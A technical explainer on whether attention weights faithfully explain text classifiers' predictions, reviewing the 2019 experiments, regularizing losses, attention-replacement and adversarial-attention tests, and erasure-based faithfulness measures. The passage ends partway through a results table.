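# Training text classifiers so that their explanations are faithful: auxiliary losses and regularizers

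## Why attention weights may not explain a classifier's prediction

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a passage, for example "positive" to a film review or "diabetes" to a hospital discharge summary. Many neural classifiers contain an attention mechanism, a layer that gives every word position a weight between 0 and 1, averages the network's internal vectors using those weights, and passes the average to the part that picks the label. In experiments published in 2019, researchers could often shuffle or replace a classifier's attention weights with hardly any change in its prediction. These results cast doubt on the practice of printing the weights as a heat map over the text and taking the darkest words as the reasons for the label, which seems natural because the weights add up to 1 and line up with the words. Later work has tried to fix the problem during training by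 adding a second objective or a constraint to the usual goal of getting the labels right.

### How the classifier gets from words to a label

Take a text of $T$ words, $x_1, \dots, x_T$. A lookup table turns each word into a vector, its embedding $e_t = \mathrm{emb}(x_t)$, which is the same wherever the word occurs. An encoder then processes the whole sequence of embeddings and produces one hidden state $h_t$, a vector of $m$ numbers, for each position $t$:

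$$h_1, \dots, h_T = \mathrm{enc}(e_1, \dots, e_T)$$

In most of the early studies, the encoder was a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network). It reads the text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. At each step, learned gates control how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new word to add. One pass runs from left to right and another from right to left, and $h_t$ joins their outputs at position $t$. In a transformer, the architecture of the BERT language model, each layer mixes information from all positions at once instead of keeping a running memory. With either encoder, $h_t$ depends on the entire text, not just on $x_t$.

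The attention mechanism compares each hidden state with a query vector $q$ to get a score $a_t$. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the dispute, give the two usual formulas, additive and scaled dot-product attention:

$$a_t = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 q) \qquad \text{or} \qquad a_t = \frac{h_t^\top q}{\sqrt{m}}$$

The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the vector $v$ hold numbers that the network learns in training. In question answering, $q$ would represent the question. A classifier with a single input text has no question, so $q$ is usually one more learned vector, the same for every text. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights $\alpha_t$ that sum to 1, the weights produce an average $s$ of the hidden states, and a linear layer with parameters $W$ and $b$ maps $s$ to a prediction $\hat y$:

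$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(a_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} \exp(a_j)}, \qquad s = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat y = \sigma(W s + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts raw scores into probabilities. Training lowers the classification loss, which is large when $\hat y$ gives the correct label a low probability. The base model is a classifier trained on this loss alone. Transformers also have attention weights inside their encoder layers, but the 2019 dispute was about the weights $\alpha_t$ in the final averaging step.

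### Faithful and plausible explanations

Whether these weights explain a prediction depends on what an explanation has to do. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithful explanations, which accurately reflect the reasoning behind the model's prediction, from plausible ones, which convince people.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose explanations are useful but not faithful. It shows a heat map with every prediction, highlighting random content words when the prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they trust the correct predictions more often and perform better with the system than without it. Yet none of the highlighted words affected the model's decision, so neither user performance nor human approval can measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg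 also reject judging faithfulness against words that people have marked as "correct", because a model may reach its answer in a way no person would, and a faithful explanation has to show how it did.

The distinction matters most where someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation of it. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) uses the same two terms and also warns that such an explanation can make a biased decision look principled. Jacovi and Goldberg add that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, since any explanation simplifies, and that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness.

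### A weight on a hidden state, read as a weight on a word

A heat map displays $\alpha_t$ over the word $x_t$, but the model applies $\alpha_t$ to the hidden state $h_t$, which can also contain information about other words. Reading the map as an explanation therefore assumes that $h_t$ still represents $x_t$. In an LSTM, the hidden state at "the" may mostly contain information about an adjective six words away.

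A line of algebra shows how much hangs on this. Because the attention weights sum to 1, the linear layer's output before $\sigma$ splits into one piece per position:

$$W s + b = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t \,(W h_t + b)$$

The bracketed term is the score the classifier would give if all the attention were on position $t$. If the encoder's states give the same score at every position, the output equals that score whatever the attention weights are. The weights shown in a heat map could then be sharply peaked and still have no effect on the predicted label.

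A position with a large attention weight may still contribute little to the prediction, because its score may be near zero. Yu and Ha (2026) make this point about attention in general in *Warranted Attention*: the weight is the proportion read from an item, and whether that item supports the correct prediction depends on the direction of its vector, the other items and the layers that follow.

### The experiments of 2019

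Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both expectations on seven binary classification datasets, as well as on question answering and natural language inference.

They compared attention weights with gradients (how sharply the output responds to a small change at each input word, with the attention held fixed) and with leave-one-out scores (how far the output moves when a word is deleted). They measured the agreement between the word rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. With a bidirectional LSTM, the average correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37 on the IMDB film reviews, about 0.4 on SST, the Stanford collection of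 single sentences labelled for sentiment, and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey. When they replaced the LSTM with a layer that transforms each word's embedding independently of its neighbours, the correlations rose to between 0.65 and 0.69 on all three datasets.

That contrast may be the paper's most informative result. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not ground truth and that the many irrelevant words in a text add noise to τ. But that noise should also have lowered the simpler encoder's scores, and it did not. The weak agreement between attention and gradients seems to arise when the encoder combines information from different words.

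To see whether different weights change the prediction, they froze the hidden states of a trained model and shuffled its attention weights 100 times per text. In many texts the median change in the output was small even where the original weights had singled out one or two words. They also searched for "adversarial" weights $\tilde\alpha$, as far as possible from the original $\alpha$ but with nearly the same prediction. For a single alternative the search problem is:

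$$\max_{\tilde\alpha} \ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha), \hat y(\alpha)\big) \le 0.01$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the distance between two sets of weights and has a maximum of about 0.69. The total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of predicted probabilities. For a large share of texts, the search came close to the maximum JSD. In one negative review containing "what a waste of time", the trained model attended to "waste". The altered weights emphasized "was" instead, but the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01.

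Discharge summaries from patients with diabetes were an exception. Altering the weights did change the prediction there, probably because a few tokens are almost enough to determine the diagnosis and the model has to find them.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a less demanding test. They checked only whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly by their effect on the decision, and left aside whether hidden states stand for words. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and ran the final layer again. They did this for topic classification and for three collections of reviews, with five or ten possible labels.

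Removing the item with the highest weight usually moved the output more than removing a random one. But in Serrano and Smith's hierarchical recurrent models, which attend to sentences, neither removal changed the decision in roughly 84 to 90% of cases. Part of this is harmless redundancy, since a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic. Serrano and Smith therefore also removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. A better ranking should need fewer removals. Ranking by attention weight often needed fewer than a random order, but it did worse than ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts on which the gradient ranking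 needed fewer outnumbered those on which the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1.

The encoder made a large difference here too. Decisions flipped much sooner when Serrano and Smith replaced the recurrent encoder with a convolutional one, in which each position uses information from only two neighbours on either side. They flipped sooner still with no encoder at all, and in that setting attention ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better. But removing the encoder lowered the accuracy of models that attend directly to words, from 62.3% to 58.2% on Yelp reviews and from 56.6% to 50.2% on Amazon reviews.

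### The reply: other weights may exist without making these ones wrong

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but disputed the experiments with altered weights. They objected first that the network computes attention weights with parameters it learned together with the rest of the model, so weights inserted by hand, separately for each text, do not belong to any trained model. Their second objection was that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that the learned weights can be one explanation without being the only one. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and a binary classifier reduces them to one number, so many weightings are bound to give the same result.

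Wiegreffe and Pinter also ran their own tests on Jain and Wallace's data. They first retrained the LSTM with attention fixed at equal weights for all positions, to see whether the task needed attention. They dropped the two news datasets after this test because attention added almost nothing there. Then they built a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours, and gave it fixed attention weights from other sources, such as the LSTM. If the LSTM's weights mark words that matter, they should help this network too. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

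| Dataset | LSTM, learned attention | LSTM, equal weights | Word-by-word network, equal weights | Word-by-word network, LSTM's weights | Word-by-word network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
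| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – | – |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – | – |

The adversary in the last column is a complete second model, which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to match the base model's predictions while keeping its attention weights far from the base model's. Its weights therefore come from a working attention mechanism. On all four datasets they found an adversary with an average JSD above 0.4 from the base model and an F1 score about as good. This supports much of Jain and Wallace's case, and Wiegreffe and Pinter say it should give pause to anyone who looks to attention for a single faithful account of a prediction. But the adversaries' weights mostly worked poorly in the word-by-word network. The IMDB adversary used for the table classified as well as the original model (0.905), but its weights lowered the word-by-word network's score to 0.700. The Diabetes comparison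 is less clear because that adversary's own score had fallen to 0.690, and on Anemia the adversary's weights worked as well as the original ones.

The guide test shows that learned weights tend to fall on words that carry information about the label, but not that the LSTM relied on those words for a particular text, which is what faithfulness requires. A model could put its attention on "waste" while its hidden states at every other position already encoded the same prediction.

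Whether attention weights explain a model's prediction is still an open question, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats it as established that a model's output does not single out one set of attention weights. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) calls the matter contested and notes that the early studies mostly covered encoder models in classification, which makes them directly relevant to classifiers and less so to text generators. Bibal and colleagues report experiments by Vashishth and colleagues in which altering the weights seriously hurt performance when the task involved a second text, as in translation, but not when the model classified a single text. Some papers still offer attention as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) does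 so for court cases, citing Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument, but at least checks the claim by deleting the sentences with the highest weights.

### A loss that rewards only the label

The 2019 studies established the problem and left clues to its cause, mainly that models behaved better when their encoders mixed words less. Tutek and Šnajder (2020) built on these clues to explain the cause in *Staying True to Your Word*. The classification loss depends only on the label, so an encoder isn't penalized for copying the prediction into every hidden state, or for dropping most of the information it received about a neutral word, as long as the label is correct. The LSTM's gates make this forgetting easy. Tutek (2022) makes the same point about the architecture in his doctoral thesis, *Extending the recurrent neural network model for improved compositional modelling*. People commonly assume that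 $h_t$ represents the word $x_t$ in context, but no component of the network ensures it.

Tutek and Šnajder call the missing word-level objective the "likely cause" and do not claim that adding one is enough to make attention trustworthy. Their description of the goal also has a weakness. They imagine an oracle that sorts words into relevant and irrelevant by a human reader's judgment, and they call attention faithful when it falls on the relevant ones. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions, that is plausibility rather than faithfulness. If a classifier has learned to rely on a stray cue, such as a reviewer's name, faithful weights would have to highlight the name. This objection does not undermine their diagnosis, because a heat map is misleading under either standard when a hidden state has lost the information about its own word.

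The remedy that follows is to make the loss of word information costly. In its general form, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{extra}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the classification loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{extra}}$ is a number that grows when the model behaves in the unwanted way, and $\lambda \ge 0$ is a weight that the developer chooses before training. The extra term might be the distance between each hidden state and its word's embedding, or the error in guessing words hidden from the encoder; neither requires anyone to mark the important words. Many settings of a network's parameters fit the labels about equally well, and the extra term tips training towards those that also keep the words. At $\lambda = 0$ the result is the base model. As $\lambda$ grows, training gives up more classification loss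 for each reduction in the extra term, and accuracy may suffer. Some methods use no extra term and instead build the constraint into the architecture, for instance by adding the embedding $e_t$ directly to the hidden state.

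## Testing whether attention and hidden states track the words

A developer can check a newly trained classifier for this loss of word information without retraining it or asking anyone to mark the important words. The developer first passes each hidden state through the final layer by itself to see which label it would give, then swaps the attention weights for other weights to see how much the predictions worsen. Tutek distinguishes two faults that can separate a hidden state from its word. In lateral information leakage, information from neighbouring words dominates a hidden state, so many positions indicate the same label. In vertical information blockage, the encoder discards a word's own information before it reaches the hidden state at that position. Either fault can occur without the other. The hidden state at "film" may still identify that word while also indicating the label for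 the whole review, or it may do neither.

### Giving one word all the attention

In a classifier with two labels, the final layer outputs a single number, the logit, and $\sigma$ turns it into the probability of the positive label. Let $z_t = W h_t + b$ be the logit that the hidden state $h_t$ would give if it received all the attention. Because the attention weights sum to 1, the output logit is the attention-weighted average of these per-word logits:

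$$W s + b = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t z_t$$

Replacing the weights $\alpha$ with other weights $\tilde\alpha$ can move this average only so far:

$$\Big|\sum_{t} (\tilde\alpha_t - \alpha_t)\, z_t\Big| \;\le\; \big(\max_t z_t - \min_t z_t\big) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t |\tilde\alpha_t - \alpha_t|$$

The last factor never exceeds 1. If the per-word logits lie close together, no rearrangement of the attention can change the prediction much.

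In an invented example, two classifiers read "a superb film", and both give the three words attention weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. They differ only in their per-word logits.

| Invented classifier | "a" | "superb" | "film" | Probability of "positive", learned attention | Probability of "positive", equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.911 | 0.897 |
| Selective | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.906 | 0.738 |

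Replacing the learned attention with equal weights lowers the leaky classifier's logit only from 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 2.4 + 0.1 × 2.1 = 2.33 to 2.17, but lowers the selective classifier's from 2.27 to 1.03. A user would see the same heat map from both, with the same label and almost the same confidence. But in the leaky classifier, the hidden state for "a" alone yields a positive prediction with a probability of 0.88. Every position already held nearly the same prediction before the attention layer, so the attention weights had little effect on the result.

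Tutek and Šnajder summarize this check in one number, the mean per-word prediction probability. For each correctly classified text, they average the probability that each hidden state alone would give the predicted label. The leaky classifier scores 0.896 and the selective one 0.673. Their base model, a bidirectional LSTM with additive attention, scored 0.887 on AG News, so the hidden state of an average word, counting words like "the" and "of", was almost enough by itself for a confident decision about the topic.

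The figure is most useful alongside the per-word logits, because a mean near 0.5 can come from neutral words or from strongly positive words that cancel strongly negative ones. Preferring a low mean also assumes that most words should be neutral. This assumption comes from Tutek and Šnajder's definition of faithful attention, which depends partly on what a human reader would judge relevant. In plots of single sentences, Tutek observed that when the base model was unsure of the label, its per-word probabilities looked much like those of the regularized models. He believes that leakage appears only when the model is confident, so confidently classified texts are the ones to inspect.

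The equation holds only if the final layer is linear and is applied directly to an attention-weighted average. If there is a nonlinear layer in between, a developer can still feed in one hidden state at a time, but the model's output is no longer an average of the results. A standard BERT classifier predicts from the vector at one special position rather than from an average, so the check applies to BERT only when the developer adds an attention layer on top.

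### Replacing the attention weights

The attention replacement test keeps the trained hidden states and the final layer, and substitutes either equal weights of $1/T$ or a random shuffle of the learned weights. In Jain and Wallace's "waste of time" review, shuffling moved the predicted probability by a median of 0.006. Tutek and Šnajder measured the damage over a whole test set instead of text by text, as the fall in F1:

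$$\Delta F_1 = F_1^{\text{trained}} - F_1^{\text{altered}}$$

F1 registers a change only when the label flips. In the invented example neither classifier's label flips, so $\Delta F_1$ would miss the difference between them. Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Toward Practical Usage of the Attention Mechanism as a Tool for Interpretability*, therefore added the Brier score, the mean squared distance between the predicted probability $\hat y_i$ and the true label $y_i$ (0 or 1) over $N$ texts:

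$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat y_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \Delta \mathrm{BS} = \mathrm{BS}^{\text{altered}} - \mathrm{BS}^{\text{trained}}$$

Lower is better, so a positive $\Delta\mathrm{BS}$ means that the new weights did harm. Equal weights raise the score by 0.003 for the leaky classifier and by 0.060 for the selective one. (Tutek's thesis subtracts in the opposite order, so a worsening comes out negative there, although he looks for the largest increase.)

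The table gives Tutek and Šnajder's 2020 results for the base model with additive attention, averaged over five training runs, with F1 in percentage points.

| Dataset | Average length in words | F1, learned attention | Drop, equal weights | Drop, shuffled weights | Mean per-word probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 17 | 84.2 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 0.712 |
| AG News | 31 | 95.9 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 0.887 |
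| 20 Newsgroups | 164 | 90.9 | 9.8 | 14.1 | 0.811 |
| IMDB | 234 | 88.3 | 10.0 | 13.4 | 0.625 |
| Anemia | 1,927 | 92.4 | 21.6 | 22.4 | 0.568 |

These numbers depend on the model setup as well as the dataset. With dot-product attention, the drop under equal weights was 35.2 points on 20 Newsgroups and 10.2 on Anemia. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) ran the same kind of test on a similar recurrent model and found smaller drops in accuracy under equal weights, of 0.8 points on SST, 0.7 on AG News and 6.3 on IMDB. To show that a new training method changed the sensitivity, researchers therefore have to train a base model in the same setup and measure its sensitivity too.

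The effect of changing attention weights also depends on when they are changed. Vashishth and colleagues compared models that had equal weights throughout training with models that received them only afterwards. Across four datasets and two architectures, accuracy fell by about 0.5 points on average when the weights were equal throughout training and 3.9 when they were made equal afterwards, because a network that never had attention learns to do without it. The gap is widest on the Diabetes dataset. An LSTM that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained on it with equal weights still reached an F1 of 0.706. When Tutek and Šnajder altered the attention of an already trained LSTM, F1 fell to 0 every time, and they left the dataset out of their table. Only changing the weights after training tests whether a given classifier depends on the ones it learned, since training with equal weights tests whether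 the task needs attention.

Two technical problems can make the test misleading. Tutek and Šnajder's dot-product attention at first learned equal weights for every text, so replacing them had no effect, regardless of the state of the encoder. The default starting values for the query vector in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, caused this, and drawing the values from a standard normal distribution fixed it. A developer who finds no drop should first check whether the learned weights were uneven. The second problem is that F1 depends on which label the classifier favours. If the new weights make it label every text negative, F1 for the positive label falls to 0. If they make it label every text positive and the labels are evenly split, F1 falls only to 0.67. The classifier is equally useless in both cases, so developers should report accuracy or the Brier score alongside F1.

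### Why long texts look more sensitive

In the table, the drops mostly grow with text length, and Tutek explains why this need not mean that the encoder treats long texts better. Equal weights give each word in a text of $T$ words a weight of $1/T$, so the informative words contribute less in longer texts unless their number grows in proportion. Suppose one word has a logit of 2.8 and all the others have 0. Equal weights give an output logit of 0.93 in a text of three words, 0.16 in a text of 17, and 0.0015 in a text of 1,927. In the longest text, any slight bias shared by the neutral words decides the label. Shuffling the weights has a similar effect, since the largest weight lands on the informative word with probability $1/T$.

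A drop of 21.6 points on Anemia and one of 2.8 on SST therefore don't show that the Anemia classifier has more trustworthy attention. The mean per-word probability has the same problem, because long texts contain more filler. It is safer to compare models on the same dataset, or texts of similar length. Length can't explain some differences between datasets, though. The AG News classifier was less sensitive than the SST classifier and had a much higher per-word probability, even though AG News items are longer on average. Leakage can explain both differences.

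### Sensitivity as evidence of faithfulness

Researchers disagree about what a large drop proves. Jain and Wallace counted a small drop against attention, but Wiegreffe and Pinter did not. Tutek and Šnajder count a large drop in a model's favour, because it means that fewer sets of weights lead to the same decision. That is a fair argument about uniqueness, because the weights in the heat map can't be the reason for the label if almost any others would have produced it. But the argument concerns weights on hidden states, and users read the heat map as showing which words mattered.

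Suppose the encoder in the invented example instead stores the positive sentiment in the hidden state for "film", so that the per-word logits for "a superb film" are 0.1, 0.2 and 2.8 and the attention weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The probabilities are again 0.906 with the learned attention and 0.738 with equal weights, and the mean per-word probability is again 0.673, so this classifier does as well as the selective one on every measure so far. But its heat map highlights "film", a word that could just as easily appear in a negative review. This can easily happen with an LSTM, because its hidden state at a later word also contains information from earlier words. Tutek and Šnajder acknowledge this gap after reporting the drops, writing that they still have to establish whether a high weight on a hidden state reflects the importance of the corresponding word.

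Vashishth and colleagues also tested natural language inference, where a model decides whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, and found that the model relied heavily on attention. When they trained it with equal attention weights, accuracy on the SNLI dataset fell from 75.7% to 33.9%, about what guessing among three labels would give. They took drops of this size as a sign that attention is interpretable in tasks with two texts. Their equations suggest a simpler explanation. The final layer receives only a weighted average of the premise's hidden states, and the hypothesis affects that average only through the attention scores, so with equal weights the classifier gets no information about the hypothesis. The drop proves that the network needs its attention layer, but it doesn't show whether the highlighted word in the premise determined the prediction.

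They also argued the converse, that attention over a single text only gates the hidden states and so doesn't reflect the model's reasoning. This seems too strong, since a gate can be decisive, as the collapse on Diabetes shows.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a stated family of interventions and a tolerance. Under this definition, a classifier that is sensitive in the replacement test has passed only for changes to the attention weights. Someone reading a heat map wants to know the effect of changing the words. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) similarly states that removing the components an explanation marks as important should degrade performance in proportion. In a heat map over text, those components are words, and the replacement test removes none of them.

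Researchers can also test whether the output changes in the predicted direction, rather than only whether it changes. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* describes experiments on text generators that first confirm that an intervention has moved 16 to 24% of the attention, and then check whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. A developer could do the same with a sentiment classifier by taking a review that contains both positive and negative words, shifting attention from "superb" to "dull", and checking that the positive probability falls. This would expose a classifier that stores its verdicts at the wrong words.

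*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) repeats Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights inserted by hand and rejects such interventions on transformers. The objection is serious for transformers, where many nonlinear layers follow the attention, but it matters less here. When the final layer is linear, new weights only produce another average of the same per-word logits, and the effect on the prediction follows exactly from the equation above. Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten go furthest in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, arguing from the philosophy of science that attention layers over text cannot supply causal explanations at all.

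A small drop is easier to interpret than a large one, but it can still result from either harmless redundancy or leakage. In the text "superb, moving, brilliant", every word might have a high logit because of its own meaning, so changing the attention would not matter. The logits of plainly neutral words distinguish the two cases. If "a" and "the" also have strongly positive logits, the verdict has leaked into their hidden states.

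### Training a second model with different attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversary escapes the charge of tampering, because its weights come from a working model. In Tutek and Šnajder's version of the test, the loss for each text, with $a$ for the adversary and $b$ for the base model, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda \, \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_a, \alpha_b)$$

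with

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_a, \alpha_b) = \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \bar\alpha) + \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_b \,\|\, \bar\alpha)$$

where $\bar\alpha$ is the average of the two sets of weights and $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \log (p_t/q_t)$. With two labels, TVD is simply the difference between the two predicted probabilities. Wiegreffe and Pinter put $\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$ in the loss, which has no upper limit, but reported their results in JSD.

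Raising $\lambda$ pushes the adversary's attention further from the base model's. On IMDB, this hardly changed the predictions. An adversary with an average JSD of 0.691, almost the maximum, differed from the base model's probabilities by 0.038 on average. On Diabetes, reaching the maximum JSD changed the predictions more, raising the TVD to 0.067 and lowering F1 from 0.775 to 0.645. Tiny changes in $\lambda$ can have a large effect. On SST, increasing it from 0.00052 to 0.000525 raised the JSD from 0.150 to 0.514 while the TVD stayed at 0.036, so a test at a single value of $\lambda$ is weak evidence.

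Ordinary retraining also changes attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter measured how much by training eight models from different random starting points. The attention weights stayed much the same on SST but varied widely on Diabetes for patients without the diagnosis. This makes it less surprising that an adversary's attention on Diabetes can be far from the original model's.

Tutek and Šnajder were initially enthusiastic about the test but drew few conclusions from it, partly because the adversary imitates the base model's predictions rather than the true labels. It must repeat the base model's mistakes, which steers it towards the same patterns in the data and probably towards similar attention. This bias makes adversaries harder to find, so it weakens the evidence from a failed search. It also weakens Tutek and Šnajder's own finding that a regularized model is harder to imitate with different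 attention. It doesn't weaken Wiegreffe and Pinter's evidence, because their searches succeeded.

Their other reason is that nobody knows which explanations the data would support. A high JSD may mean that the adversary found a misleading set of weights or just another reasonable one. This difference doesn't matter if two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, which Jacovi and Goldberg identify as the assumption behind the test. Under that assumption, different heat maps for matching predictions prove that the heat maps are unfaithful, however sensible both look. But the assumption is doubtful, since one model may recognize a bad review by "waste" and another by "boring", in which case their heat maps should differ.

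### Estimating how much of the word survives

None of these tests measures blockage directly. A logit of 0.1 at "a" could mean either that the hidden state represents "a" as neutral or that it has lost the word altogether. To distinguish these cases, Tutek and Šnajder estimate the mutual information between embeddings and hidden states, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Nobody can compute this exactly for continuous vectors of 150 or 300 numbers, so they sort the vectors into groups and estimate it from the group labels.

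They choose 1,000 words and collect up to a million occurrences of them, each with its embedding and its hidden state. A clustering algorithm, mini-batch k-means, then sorts the embeddings into 1,000 groups and, separately, the hidden states into another 1,000. If $p(i,j)$ is the share of occurrences whose embedding falls in group $i$ and whose hidden state falls in group $j$, the estimate is

$$I = \sum_{i,j} p(i,j) \log \frac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}$$

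The estimate is 0 when the hidden state's group gives no clue to the embedding's group. Every occurrence of a word has the same embedding, so the embedding's group nearly identifies the word, and the estimate measures how well the hidden state still identifies it. Tutek illustrates the method as a check on whether both vectors fall in the same cluster, but the two sets of vectors are clustered separately and share no labels, so the estimate depends only on which groups occur together.

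For the base model with additive attention, the estimate for the 1,000 most frequent words was 1.57 on 20 Newsgroups, 1.94 on AG News, 2.32 on SST, 2.46 on IMDB and 3.71 on Anemia. A random sample that included rarer words gave slightly higher values, from 1.83 to 3.78. The estimate depends on the choice of words and the number of groups, so it is mainly useful for comparing models on the same data. Adding the embedding to each hidden state raises it on all five datasets.

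The method comes from *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* by Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), who followed words through the layers of much larger models, using 5 million occurrences and 10,000 groups. They found that a model trained to predict the next word lost information about the current word from layer to layer, and that a translation model lost much less. They also warned that it is difficult to estimate mutual information from samples of high-dimensional vectors, and used another statistical method to corroborate their results.

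A low estimate could mean either that the encoder dropped the word or that context overwrote it, and Tutek and Šnajder mention both possibilities for their base model. A high estimate doesn't show that the classifier uses the word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes the general point that information can be present without being used. For example, a developer could append each word's embedding to its hidden state and set the final layer's parameters for the appended numbers to zero. The hidden states would then identify every word perfectly, but the predictions would still come entirely from the leaked verdict. To find out whether the classifier uses a word, one has to change the text, such as by deleting the word.

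## Testing an explanation by removing words

In an erasure test, the tester removes the words that an explanation ranks highest, or keeps only those words, then reruns the classifier and records how the prediction changes. Serrano and Smith removed attention weights and left the text unchanged, so their results concern hidden states. Deleting the word "superb" removes more, because it also removes whatever the encoder had copied from that word into the hidden states at "a" and "film". The same test works for an attention heat map and for any other attribution, meaning a set of scores for how much each input word contributed to the prediction.

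### Four measures and an example

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label, defined two widely used measures. Both start from a rationale $r$, the subset of words that a person or a model marks as the reason for the label. Let $p(\cdot)$ be the probability of the label that the classifier chose for the full text $x$, and let $x \setminus r$ be the text without the rationale. Then

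$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

High comprehensiveness means that removing the rationale lowered the classifier's confidence. Sufficiency near zero means the rationale alone gave almost the same confidence as the full text. Either value can be negative if removing words raises the classifier's confidence. Some later papers reverse the sign of sufficiency, so whether higher or lower is better depends on the paper.

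Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, looked at the label instead of the probability. They counted how often it changed when they deleted the single top-ranked word. They also deleted words from the top of the ranking downwards until the label changed. If text $i$ has $T_i$ words and changes label after $c_i$ deletions, the average fraction over $N$ texts is

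$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{c_i}{T_i}$$

and a lower value counts in the explanation's favour.

Suppose an invented sentiment classifier reads "a superb, moving film" and gives these probabilities for "positive" as words disappear:

| Words left | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| a superb, moving film | 0.92 |
| a superb, moving | 0.91 |
| superb, moving | 0.90 |
| a superb film | 0.84 |
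| a moving film | 0.75 |
| moving | 0.70 |
| a film | 0.45 |
| (none) | 0.40 |

One heat map ranks the words "superb", "moving", "film", "a". Another ranks them "film", "a", "superb", "moving", which might happen if the encoder had stored the information behind its prediction at the position of "film". With the top two words as the rationale, the measures are as follows.

| Measure | "superb" first | "film" first |
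|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.92 − 0.45 = 0.47 | 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02 |
| Sufficiency | 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02 | 0.92 − 0.45 = 0.47 |
| Label flips without the top word | no (0.75) | no (0.91) |
| Fraction deleted when the label flips | 2/4 = 0.50 | 4/4 = 1.00 |

Three of the measures detect the bad heat map, which the attention replacement test could not do. The top-word test misses it because "moving" alone keeps the label positive. That test is also coarse in practice. In Chrysostomou and Aletras's unmodified models, deleting the word with the most attention flipped 16.7% of decisions on the short SST sentences and 3.0% on the long Anemia records.

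Attention gives every word a score, so the tester must decide how many of the top-scoring words make up the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues either used the average number of words that people had marked in that dataset, or averaged the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words. They also scored random rankings for comparison. The table shows their averaged results for a film review classifier, an LSTM on top of BERT. LIME is an attribution method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the text. The agreement column is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when the words that people marked are nearer the top of the ranking.

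| Ranking | Agreement with human marks | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
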